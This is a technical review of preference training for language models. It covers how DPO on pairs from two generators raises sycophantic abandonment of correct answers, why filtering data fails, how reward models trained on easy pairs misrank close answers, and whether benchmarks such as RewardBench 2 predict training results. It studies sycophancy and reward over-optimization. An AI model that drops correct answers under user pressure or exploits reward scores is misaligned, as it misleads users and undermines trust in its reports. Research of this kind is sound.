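Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, which, unlike style, hardly appears in the training data. Their test asks a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects to the answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagrees. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in their study had answered correctly, and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

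| Training of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| DPO on the judged half | 21.1% |
| DPO on the constructed half | 38.1% |
| DPO on the constructed half with labels reversed | 0.6% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the constructed half, but its table of results gives 38.1%.)

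Reversing the labels isn't a usable remedy, because it trains the policy to prefer the answers of a much worse model. MMLU accuracy fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, mostly because the policy became so wordy that many answers hit the test's length limit before naming an option. Reversal is still a very informative control, because the prompts and answers were identical, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

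A second policy gave a similar result. Before DPO, Tülu-3-8B-SFT abandoned 11.4% of its correct answers. DPO on the original judged data lowered the rate to 7.0%, but DPO on the same prompts with answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it to 27.0%.

The increase depends on how the user objects. In an additional test where the user named a specific wrong option, Olmo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. Tülu's rate fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after training on the constructed pairs. A difference between the two Qwen generators may explain this. When the user objected without naming an option, Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B gave in 0.6% of the time. When the user named an option, the rates were 54% and 59%. The larger model gave in more often only when the objection was vague, and the policies seem to have learned this difference.

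### Predicting the increase from the two generators

Olmo 3 gave in almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B, the model that wrote its chosen answers. Imitation alone wouldn't produce that difference, but training on the contrast between two generators could, as in the test with bold headings.

Blank and colleagues turn this idea into a predictor. If each side has a single generator, the ratio of chosen to rejected shares in Pan and colleagues' formula is just the ratio of the two generators' probabilities. Blank and colleagues replace it with the ratio of how often the generators give in:

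predictor = ln(chosen generator's rate / rejected generator's rate).

For the two Qwen3 models, the ratio is about 22.5, so the predictor is 3.1. The predictor is zero if both generators give in equally often. It follows only informally from the formula, which describes answers to the training prompts. Almost none of those prompts contain an objection, so using the predictor assumes that the policy carries the contrast over to conversations that do.

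The researchers tested the predictor by training Olmo 3 on 15 more pairings of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The predictor explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates (R² = 0.76). The judged half also fitted the trend when the researchers averaged the rates of its many generators.

Most of that fit comes from one model, Qwen3 0.6B, which has by far the lowest rate and so appears in every pairing with an extreme predictor value. Without those six pairings, a recalculation from the published rates gives an R² of about 0.2. The predictor is therefore useful for spotting very unequal generators but not for ranking the rest. For example, Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring the 14B model's answers doubled Olmo 3's rate to 24.5%.

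The OLMo 2 pairings are evidence that the generators' behavior matters, not just their size. The 32B model gives in less often than the 7B model. Training Olmo 3 to prefer the 32B model's answers left its rate of giving in at 11.9%, while training it to prefer the 7B model's answers raised the rate to 17.9%.

Methods other than DPO also produce the effect. Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with six others that learn from chosen and rejected answers (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), and its rate ended between 32% and 45%. The figures for IPO and one version of APO, both among the higher ones, are less reliable because those models often gave no readable answer. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, a little under half of DPO's increase. So the contrast with the rejected answers accounts for a large part of the effect, but imitating the chosen ones also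 contributes.

### Why removing bad examples barely helps

Blank and colleagues looked for the pairs that could have caused such a habit and found almost none. Only 4% of the pairs contain a conversation with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and the model does not wrongly give in to any of those corrections.

The pairs don't reward agreement in general, either. An LLM judge, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. A person reading the pairs would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

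Automatic filtering also failed. The researchers used a method from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The method compares the model's internal activity before and after DPO, then finds the training pairs whose two answers differ in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs didn't lower the rate. In another test, the researchers used a different method to select the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage giving in. With Olmo 3's usual settings, these pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones.

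Dataset size helps explain why. Olmo 3's rate was 14.3% after 10,000 random constructed pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. If every pair contributes a little, removing 60,000 still leaves far more than enough to produce the habit. Removing most of the data would work, but the policy would also lose much of the improvement the data was meant to provide.

Filtering works much better when the unwanted behavior is in the answers themselves. DPO made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests that it had refused before. Goodfire reduced this compliance by 63% when it removed the pairs that its method flagged, and by 78% when it swapped their labels instead. The larger reduction from swapping suggests that many of those pairs had the wrong answer marked as better.

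Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to find such problems before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They split a model's internal activity into separate concepts, pass the pairs through the model, and test which concepts are more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. According to Goodfire, the resulting predictions closely match the changes DPO then makes (R² = 0.9).

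In Olmo 3's preference data, this tracing revealed pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected answer is a refusal. Correcting for them kept DPO's performance gains without the loss of safety. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed Olmo, notes that such tracing requires access to the individual pairs and intermediate versions of the model, which few developers publish.

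Goodfire also reports that DPO on this data left overall sycophancy about unchanged, except for flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Blank and colleagues, because flattery and giving up a correct answer are different behaviors, and one can increase without the other.

Some remedies don't require finding the responsible pairs. Bhalla and colleagues planted unwanted traits in 5% of a dataset and tried four ways of keeping a Llama model from learning them. Removing the words that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness. The other three methods were more consistent. One adds a prompt during training that asks for the trait, so that the policy is less likely to adopt it generally. Another shifts the model's internal activity toward the trait during training, and the third subtracts a score for the trait from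 the reward. These methods might also work on a habit spread thinly over a whole dataset, but we can't tell from this test because the planted traits were visible in the chosen answers.

### Do on-policy pairs avoid these problems?

When both answers are samples from the current policy, knowing which model wrote an answer can't help predict the label, because the same model wrote both. Each feature is equally likely to appear in either answer, so p equals q and the formula gives an accuracy of ½.

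The judge can bring a clue back, however. Suppose the policy uses bold text in a share p of its answers, and the judge picks the bold answer with probability j when only one of the two has it. Bold text then predicts the label with accuracy

½ + p(1−p)(2j−1).

Suppose half of the current model's answers have bold text, and the judge picks the bold answer in 70% of the pairs where only one answer has it. Predicting the judge's choice from bold text alone, and guessing at random when both answers or neither have it, is then right 60% of the time. If the judge always picked the bold answer, this accuracy would rise to only 75%, whereas in constructed pairs a single feature can predict the preferred answer 100% of the time. A feature that the current model never uses can't help predict the judge's choice between its answers.

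On-policy pairs should therefore transmit weaker biases, but repeated training can strengthen those biases. With the same judge, a feature found in 10% of answers predicts the label only 54% of the time. As training makes the feature more common, this figure rises towards 60%. The increasing answer length in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs may be an example.

None of these studies trained a policy only on its own judged answers and then measured style or sycophancy, so the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues tested maths pairs in which one model wrote both the right answer and the wrong one. Their results suggest that pairs can be useful without a difference between generators, but the gain was small and the model that wrote the answers wasn't the policy being trained.

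Training on Tülu 3's original data made the model give in less often, but only about 7% of the pairs included the policy's own answers. The improvement therefore more likely came from the variety of generators or from the judge.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was almost on-policy, yet the rate stayed at about 33%. This suggests that on-policy training doesn't remove the habit of giving in unless the rewards address it. A judge or rater who likes agreement could even create the habit, because the policy will sometimes give in and sometimes hold firm, and the label would then directly favor giving in.

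Researchers could run the missing experiment by sampling two answers to each of the same prompts from Olmo 3's SFT model, having a judge label them, and then running DPO and the objection test as before. If the rate stayed near 12%, that would be good evidence that the contrast between generators caused most of the increase.

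## What a reward model trained on easy pairs can say about close answers

The experiments on style and sycophancy trained policies directly on constructed pairs. Developers can also train a reward model on easy pairs and use it to score a policy's answers as the policy improves. The reward model then has to rank answers that are all fairly good, although its training data mostly compared good answers with bad ones. Several projects since 2019 have built useful reward models this way. But easy pairs may contain no information about what separates one good answer from another, in which case collecting more of them doesn't help.

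### Rankings without raters

An early version of the idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, started from a few mediocre demonstrations of Atari games and simulated robot movement. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones. More random actions should mean worse play, so D-REX can rank the runs by how many random actions were added, without a rater. It trains a reward model on pairs of runs with the usual logistic loss, then uses PPO to train a new policy on the reward model's scores.

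The new policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Breakout, for example, it scored 94.7 against 59, but in Pong it lost badly (−9.5 against 14). These figures are for the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance. Brown and colleagues also tested the reward model on runs by policies that played better than the demonstrator. In most tasks its scores tracked the true scores fairly well, so it could extrapolate to better play than it had seen in training.

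Games may be unusually well suited to learning from easy pairs, because whatever separates a random player from a mediocre one, such as avoiding collisions, often separates a mediocre player from a good one too. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that in more complex tasks, adding noise may not always worsen performance.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, applied similar reasoning to chatbots in a system called ALMoST. They had LLaMA models of three sizes answer about 10,000 prompts, and gave each model one to five example dialogues to imitate. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples writes the better answer. Filtering left about 13,000 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with 65.2% of the human labels in Anthropic's first-stage helpfulness data, compared with 71.8% for one trained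 on about 44,000 of the human labels and 59.4% for always picking the longer answer.

Kim and colleagues describe their result as 90% of the performance of the model trained on human labels. However, guessing already gets 50%, so their model achieved only 70% of the human-label model's improvement over guessing. Much of its accuracy also depended on the filters. Without the filter that mainly removed suspiciously short chosen answers, accuracy fell to 55.5%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer. Another filter kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, agreed with its label. That second model scored 63.7% by itself, so the constructed pairs added little accuracy beyond what it already had.

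Not all of these pairs were easy, either. When GPT-4 compared the LLaMA models' answers with those of another chatbot, the 7-billion-parameter model with one example won 12 of 160 comparisons, the 13-billion-parameter model with three examples won 17, and the best configuration won 77. Pairs of answers from the weaker configurations were probably close in quality, so their labels must often have been wrong.

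### Best and worst of 64

In the two earlier methods, the reward model learned from answers or runs that didn't come from the policy it would later judge. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) also paired answers that were far apart in quality, but sampled them from the policy itself. They trained a first preference model on half of a human-labeled dataset, drew 64 answers to each new prompt, and used that model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the final reward model on an equal mixture of human-labeled pairs and these new ones. The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often the reward model's pick from 64 answers beat an ordinary answer, according to a separate rater model.

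| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of best-of-64 pick |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| and two plain samples per prompt | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| and the best sample over a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| and the best sample over the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain pairs did slight harm because the first model mislabeled many of them. The wide pairs helped about as much as the other half of the human labels, or more. Some of the gain may come from the labeling model, which compared two answers directly instead of scoring each separately. Its labels also matched 72.5% of human labels, so by this measure the final reward model was only as good as the labeling model.

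The win rate is a lenient test of how well the reward model ranks good answers. If the rater made no mistakes, a win rate of 90.4% would mean that the reward model's picks were better than 90.4% of ordinary answers on average. A perfect reward model's picks from 64 would average 98.5%. Some of this shortfall may be noise in the rater, but the reward model could still make many errors in ranking the best answers. The training data does little to correct such errors. The worst of 64 answers is practically never better than the policy's median answer, so the new pairs never compare two good answers.

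Always picking a best and a worst answer can also teach a reward model differences that don't exist. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a prompt to which the policy answered both "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". These mean the same thing, but pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one trained the reward model to prefer the second wording.

Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs may still be worth including when people label them, because human labels reflect true preferences better than an imperfect model's labels do. They note that Stiennon and colleagues (2020) made a reward model worse by removing human-labeled pairs with uncertain labels.

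### A preference that easy pairs can't reveal

Brown and colleagues say D-REX works partly because it can ignore irrelevant features. If a feature is equally common at every level of noise, it probably doesn't affect the score. A reward model for language could ignore an important feature for the same reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that obviously bad rejected answers may teach a reward model about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

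Suppose the true score is the sum of basic competence and subtle correctness, each with a weight of 1. In every easy pair, the chosen answer leads by 4 on competence and by 0.4 on correctness. A reward model that gives competence a weight of 1.1 and ignores correctness fits these pairs as well as the true weights do.

| Pair | Difference in competence | Difference in correctness | Gap with weights 1 and 1 | Gap with weights 1.1 and 0 |
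|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Close | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.11 |

In the close pair, one answer is slightly less competent but more often correct. It should win by 0.4, but the second reward model prefers the other answer. A million more easy pairs wouldn't expose the error, because the two models make the same prediction for every one of them. The same is true of any weights that satisfy

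4 × competence weight + 0.4 × correctness weight = 4.4.

The model ranks the close pair correctly only if the correctness weight is above about 0.22. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them in the ratio of 4 to 0.4, and they end near 1.09 and 0.11. The correctness weight is the smaller one, so the close pair gets a gap of −0.05 and is ranked wrongly. A real reward model could do better because it starts from a pretrained language model that may already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but that advantage would come from pretraining rather than from the easy pairs.

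Brown and colleagues prove that each random comparison halves the remaining possible weights on average, so seven are enough to rule out 99% of them. The easy pairs here all repeat the same comparison, so they are far from random. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure this problem with a number they call connectivity. For a score that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It shows how much the pairs vary in the direction they cover worst, and it is zero in this example.

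To tell the two reward models apart, a developer needs pairs in which competence and correctness differ in another ratio. The close pair would work, but it would need about 170 labels for a 5% risk of error either way, because the answer that should win would do so 60% of the time under the true weights and 47% under the others. Pairs with equal competence and a difference of 2 in correctness would need only about 13 labels, because the rates would be 88% and 50%.

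A developer could therefore supply the missing data without frontier pairs, by pairing a strong answer with a copy that contains a subtle planted mistake. However, Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit pairs made by editing one answer into the other. They show that the model is appropriate when the chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt.

Real easy pairs also vary more than those in the example, so they usually contain some information about correctness. But at a gap of 4.4 the label is nearly certain, and p·(1−p) is about a twentieth of its value for the close pair. The same variation in correctness therefore provides about 20 times less information in an easy pair.

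### What two generators teach a reward model

In constructed pairs, the choice of generators determines the label, rather than a rater who weighs competence against correctness. Pan and colleagues derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss and found that its implicit reward depends on how much more common an answer is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Pukdee and colleagues proved the same for reward models. If the two generators write independently, the learned score is the log of the ratio between the chosen generator's probability of writing the answer and the rejected generator's, plus a constant for each prompt.

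Suppose the large generator gets a subtle point right in 55% of its answers and the small one in 50%. If other features are independent of this one, getting the point right raises the score by ln(0.55/0.50) − ln(0.45/0.50), or 0.20. Now suppose the large generator uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%. By the same calculation, bold text raises the score by 2.23, 11 times as much as getting the point right. The bonus for bold text hardly matters when one answer is coherent and the other isn't, but it can determine which of two good answers scores higher.

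On-policy pairs with a wide gap have a different weakness. Suppose the chosen answer is the best of 16 samples and the rejected answer is another random sample. In a simplified version of this setup, Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned score still puts all answers in the right order, given unlimited data. Their formula implies a gap between two answers of about

15 × ln(percentile of the better answer / percentile of the worse answer).

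An answer at the 20th percentile then scores 3.3 higher than one at the 16th, but an answer at the 99th scores only 0.6 higher than one at the 95th. The best answers have such similar scores that a small error can reverse their order.

### The closest tests so far

I found no experiment from 2026 that trains a reward model only on easy pairs and then tests it on close answers from a strong policy. One may exist, but the results I found address the question only indirectly.

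Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks to score 16 artificial items and varied how good the rejected items were. Accuracy on all possible pairs was poor with both the easiest and the hardest rejected items, which gave low connectivity. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the best accuracy, 82.2%. Of the other three datasets, SHP gave the smallest gaps between learned scores but the highest accuracy, 78.4%. The remaining two, one of them Anthropic's, had larger gaps but lower connectivity, and gave 74.0% and 74.8%. This suggests that covering the right comparisons can matter more than wide gaps between scores, although the datasets also differed in subject and in who labeled them.

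In their other study, Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of sampled answers before pairing the best of four with a random one. For maths, their test paired correct solutions with the highest-scoring incorrect ones, which resembles the comparison that matters in practice. Using more high-scoring samples lowered accuracy on this test. The correct and incorrect answers in the test differed by about 10 points on the labeling model's scale (25 against 15), so extra samples near the top added few useful comparisons. It seems that training pairs should resemble the pairs the reward model will judge, which for a strong policy are close pairs of good answers.

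### Why errors among the best answers do the most damage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why developers should care about such answers in particular. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the reference model. The best policy under this rule is

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ).

An answer's weight therefore grows exponentially with its score. Zhang and colleagues describe each answer by its true percentile among the reference model's answers, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the reward model shuffles these percentiles. Their theorem has two parts. First, shuffling doesn't change how far the policy moves from the reference model. Second, the chance that the new policy's answer beats one from the reference model is

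win rate = average true percentile, with each answer weighted by exp( r/β ).

Under this formula, some kinds of error do more damage than others. The policy moves moderately far from the reference model with a β of 0.1 and further with a β of 0.02.

| Reward model's ranking | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8% | 98.0% |
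| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| All but the best tenth in reverse order | 64.2% | 97.4% |

Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers barely reduces the benefit of training, while reversing the best half removes most of it. Reversing the best half also causes over-optimization, with the win rate falling from 59.5% to 52.0% as the policy moves further toward high-scoring answers. In the last row, the reward model is wrong about nine tenths of the answers, but strong optimization still works because the policy ends up producing answers from the tenth that the reward model ranks correctly.

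The theorem assumes that a reward model's error depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. This excludes the stylistic biases that constructed pairs can cause. Even without this assumption, training moves the policy toward high-scoring answers, so the reward model's errors on those answers have the largest effect.

### Why a stronger model's answers are a poor substitute

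A policy rarely writes excellent answers at the start of training, so one option is to get them from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 5,000 medical prompts. Both answers in each pair came from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, in one dataset and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. GPT-4.1 labeled all the pairs. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset, then trained a policy on that reward model's scores. The win rates compare each trained policy with a finished Qwen model, as judged by GPT-4.1. HealthBench scores medical answers with criteria written by experts.

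| Reward model's training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training of the policy | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on the stronger model's answers produced a worse reward model. With 1,000 test prompts, the 4.4-point difference in win rate is a little over two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. Using both datasets doubled the number of labels and raised the win rate, but didn't improve the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features from Gemini's answers that GPT-4.1 happens to favor.

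Two answers from Gemini are probably fairly close in quality, so this result is evidence that even close pairs of excellent answers can fail as training data when they come from a model unlike the policy. It isn't evidence against easy pairs. A reward model may learn what separates two Gemini answers and still miss a mistake that only the weaker policy makes. Zhang and colleagues add that other teams have trained good reward models on other models' answers with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

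*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a counterexample. Its reward is based on a judge model's probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated these probabilities once, on answers from four other models, then used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy didn't learn to exploit the reward. The run was short, and the questions had definite answers, which probably made judging easier than in open-ended medical advice.

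### Turning close comparisons into rubrics

Zhang and colleagues' solution still uses strong models' answers, but not to train a reward model. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each prompt, listing yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A smaller model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

A first rubric often can't separate two strong answers. In one example, the prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two Gemini answers both diagnose a blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compares the two answers and revises the rubric. One new criterion requires urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer mentions imaging. Under the revised rubric, the answers score 25 and 22 out of 27. The procedure can repeat this step several times, always with the two answers that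 score highest under the latest rubric.

A single label on this pair would have shown only which answer was better. The comparison instead identifies the feature that separates the two answers and gives it a weight. In the two-feature example, this would mean adding subtle correctness to the score by hand.

The next table shows results for the medical prompts. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a pool of 16 leading models. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from the finished Qwen3-8B and from its much weaker base version.

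| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, strong answers | Agreement, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| after comparing one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| after one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| after four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| after four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

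Refining the rubrics by comparing great answers raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 by up to 9 points on strong answers and by less than 4 on weak ones. Even the best rubrics agreed with it on only about half of the strong pairs, though Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as a mistake. Win rates on finance prompts also rose, from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer training runs, policies trained with the first rubrics soon peaked and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer before over-optimization began.

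GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which may inflate the win rates. The HealthBench scores, which are more independent, also improved. The rubrics' advantage over an ordinary reward model is harder to measure. The best rubrics led to a win rate of 34.4%, against 26.8% for the reward model trained on the policy's own answers, but they also relied on GPT-4.1 for every training prompt. After one great pair, the rubrics did no better than that reward model.

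### Learning how strong a preference is

Easy pairs would be more useful if their labels showed how large each gap was. In the easy pair from the two-feature example, the true weights give a gap of 4.4. In a second pair, where the chosen answer leads by 4 on competence and 1.4 on correctness, they give a gap of 5.4. A reward model that ignores correctness predicts 4.4 for both. Labels that record only which answer is better barely reveal this error, because the better answer in the second pair wins 99.5% of the time under the true weights and 98.8% under the model that ignores correctness. It would take about 1,400 labels to tell which is right. A rater who could reliably report that the second preference is stronger would immediately rule out the model that ignores correctness.

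ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, trains reward models on this kind of information. It puts comparisons into small groups, such as those made by one rater, and orders them within each group by some sign of how strong the preference was. Training teaches the model to score the chosen answer higher and to leave a larger gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. Only the order within a group matters, so it isn't a problem if one rater is always slower or more emphatic than another. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

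Reliable signs of how strongly raters prefer an answer are hard to find. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Using agreement among the four as the sign raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' own reports of a "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and Llama 2's margin for stated strength had a similarly small effect. The time raters took to decide didn't work well, perhaps because they had to fill in other information before submitting their choice.

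Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, but it gives repeated labels a use besides correcting mistakes. A split vote shows that two answers are close, and ordinary training discards that information by keeping only the majority's choice. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train language model policies with these reward models, so the effect on the policies' answers is unknown.

### When a tie is the right verdict

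Sometimes a reward model shouldn't rank close answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that popular reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. In one example, the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win one, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

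A reward model can separate good answers from bad ones perfectly and still rank the good ones by something irrelevant. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because they count one answer in every pair as better. Viswanathan and colleagues analyze a case in which irrelevant features shift each score by up to half the difference between two neighboring levels of quality. The reward model never ranks a worse answer first, but it gives only 19% of equally good pairs scores within a tenth of a level of each other. Reinforcement learning can exploit even small differences between these scores.

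As a remedy, they estimate how uncertain each score is by randomly switching off parts of the reward model and scoring the answer again. They then group answers whose scores can't be told apart and give them the same reward. On tests of maths and instruction-following, policies trained this way were never significantly worse than policies trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. Grouping reduces the harm from a reward model that can't rank close answers reliably, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to rank them. In the two-feature example, it would turn the wrong ranking of the close pair into a tie, so the policy would learn nothing about subtle correctness from that pair.

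## Which reward model tests predict training results: RewardBench 2 and later studies

A reward model that can't rank a strong policy's answers may still do well on standard tests. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with good and bad answers, because training a policy with every candidate would cost too much. Since 2024, several teams have trained policies with many different reward models to test whether benchmarks identify the best ones. Accuracy often predicts best-of-n results well, but for reinforcement learning it mainly helps to rule out bad reward models.

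### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and gets credit only if the one good answer scores highest, so random guessing gives 25%. The last column shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average.

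| Domain | Prompts | Good answer | Bad answers | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often planted | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the constraint | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses a harmful request | Comply | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
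| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers | Several incorrect ones | 81.2 |

The ties domain has prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the margin between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9, "green" 4 and a wrong answer 1. The order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 5 points, while the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 3. Reinforcement learning would then reward switching from "green" to "red" more than switching from the wrong answer to "green".

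Many of the comparisons in RewardBench 2 resemble constructed pairs. For the focus domain, a language model altered each prompt so that answers to the new version would be off-topic for the original, and the top reward model almost never preferred these answers. It did much worse on precise instructions, where all four answers come from the same model. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models had more difficulty detecting natural factual errors than planted ones. A reward model with a high average score may therefore still have difficulty detecting the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

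### Strong in best-of-n, weak in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT on seven benchmarks. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation was therefore measured on answers that vary a lot in quality, and it may not hold for answers closer in quality.

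They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and the version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO averages 60.3. Below, "Tülu" data means the Tülu 3 preference pairs, and "Skywork" data means 80,000 pairs collected from other public datasets.

| Reward model starts from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
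| Tülu 3 8B, final | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | Both | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
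| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, reversed labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

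The first nine reward models' scores span 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies they trained differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored just 55.6. The benchmark does identify the reward models trained on reversed labels, which produced clearly worse policies.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Preference data can't fully explain this, because with the same Tülu data and training settings, a Llama-based reward model led to a score of 56.4, while two Tülu-based ones led to 59.5 and 60.3. This gap appeared even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is closely related to the Tülu models, since Meta and the Tülu developers started from the same base model and trained it differently.

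Reward models trained only on Skywork data also lagged in PPO, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the different prompts. However, the Tülu data also included answers from the policy, so familiar answers may have helped as much as familiar prompts. The two Skywork-only models were unimpressive in best-of-16 too, so only the Llama-based models did well in best-of-16 but poorly in PPO.

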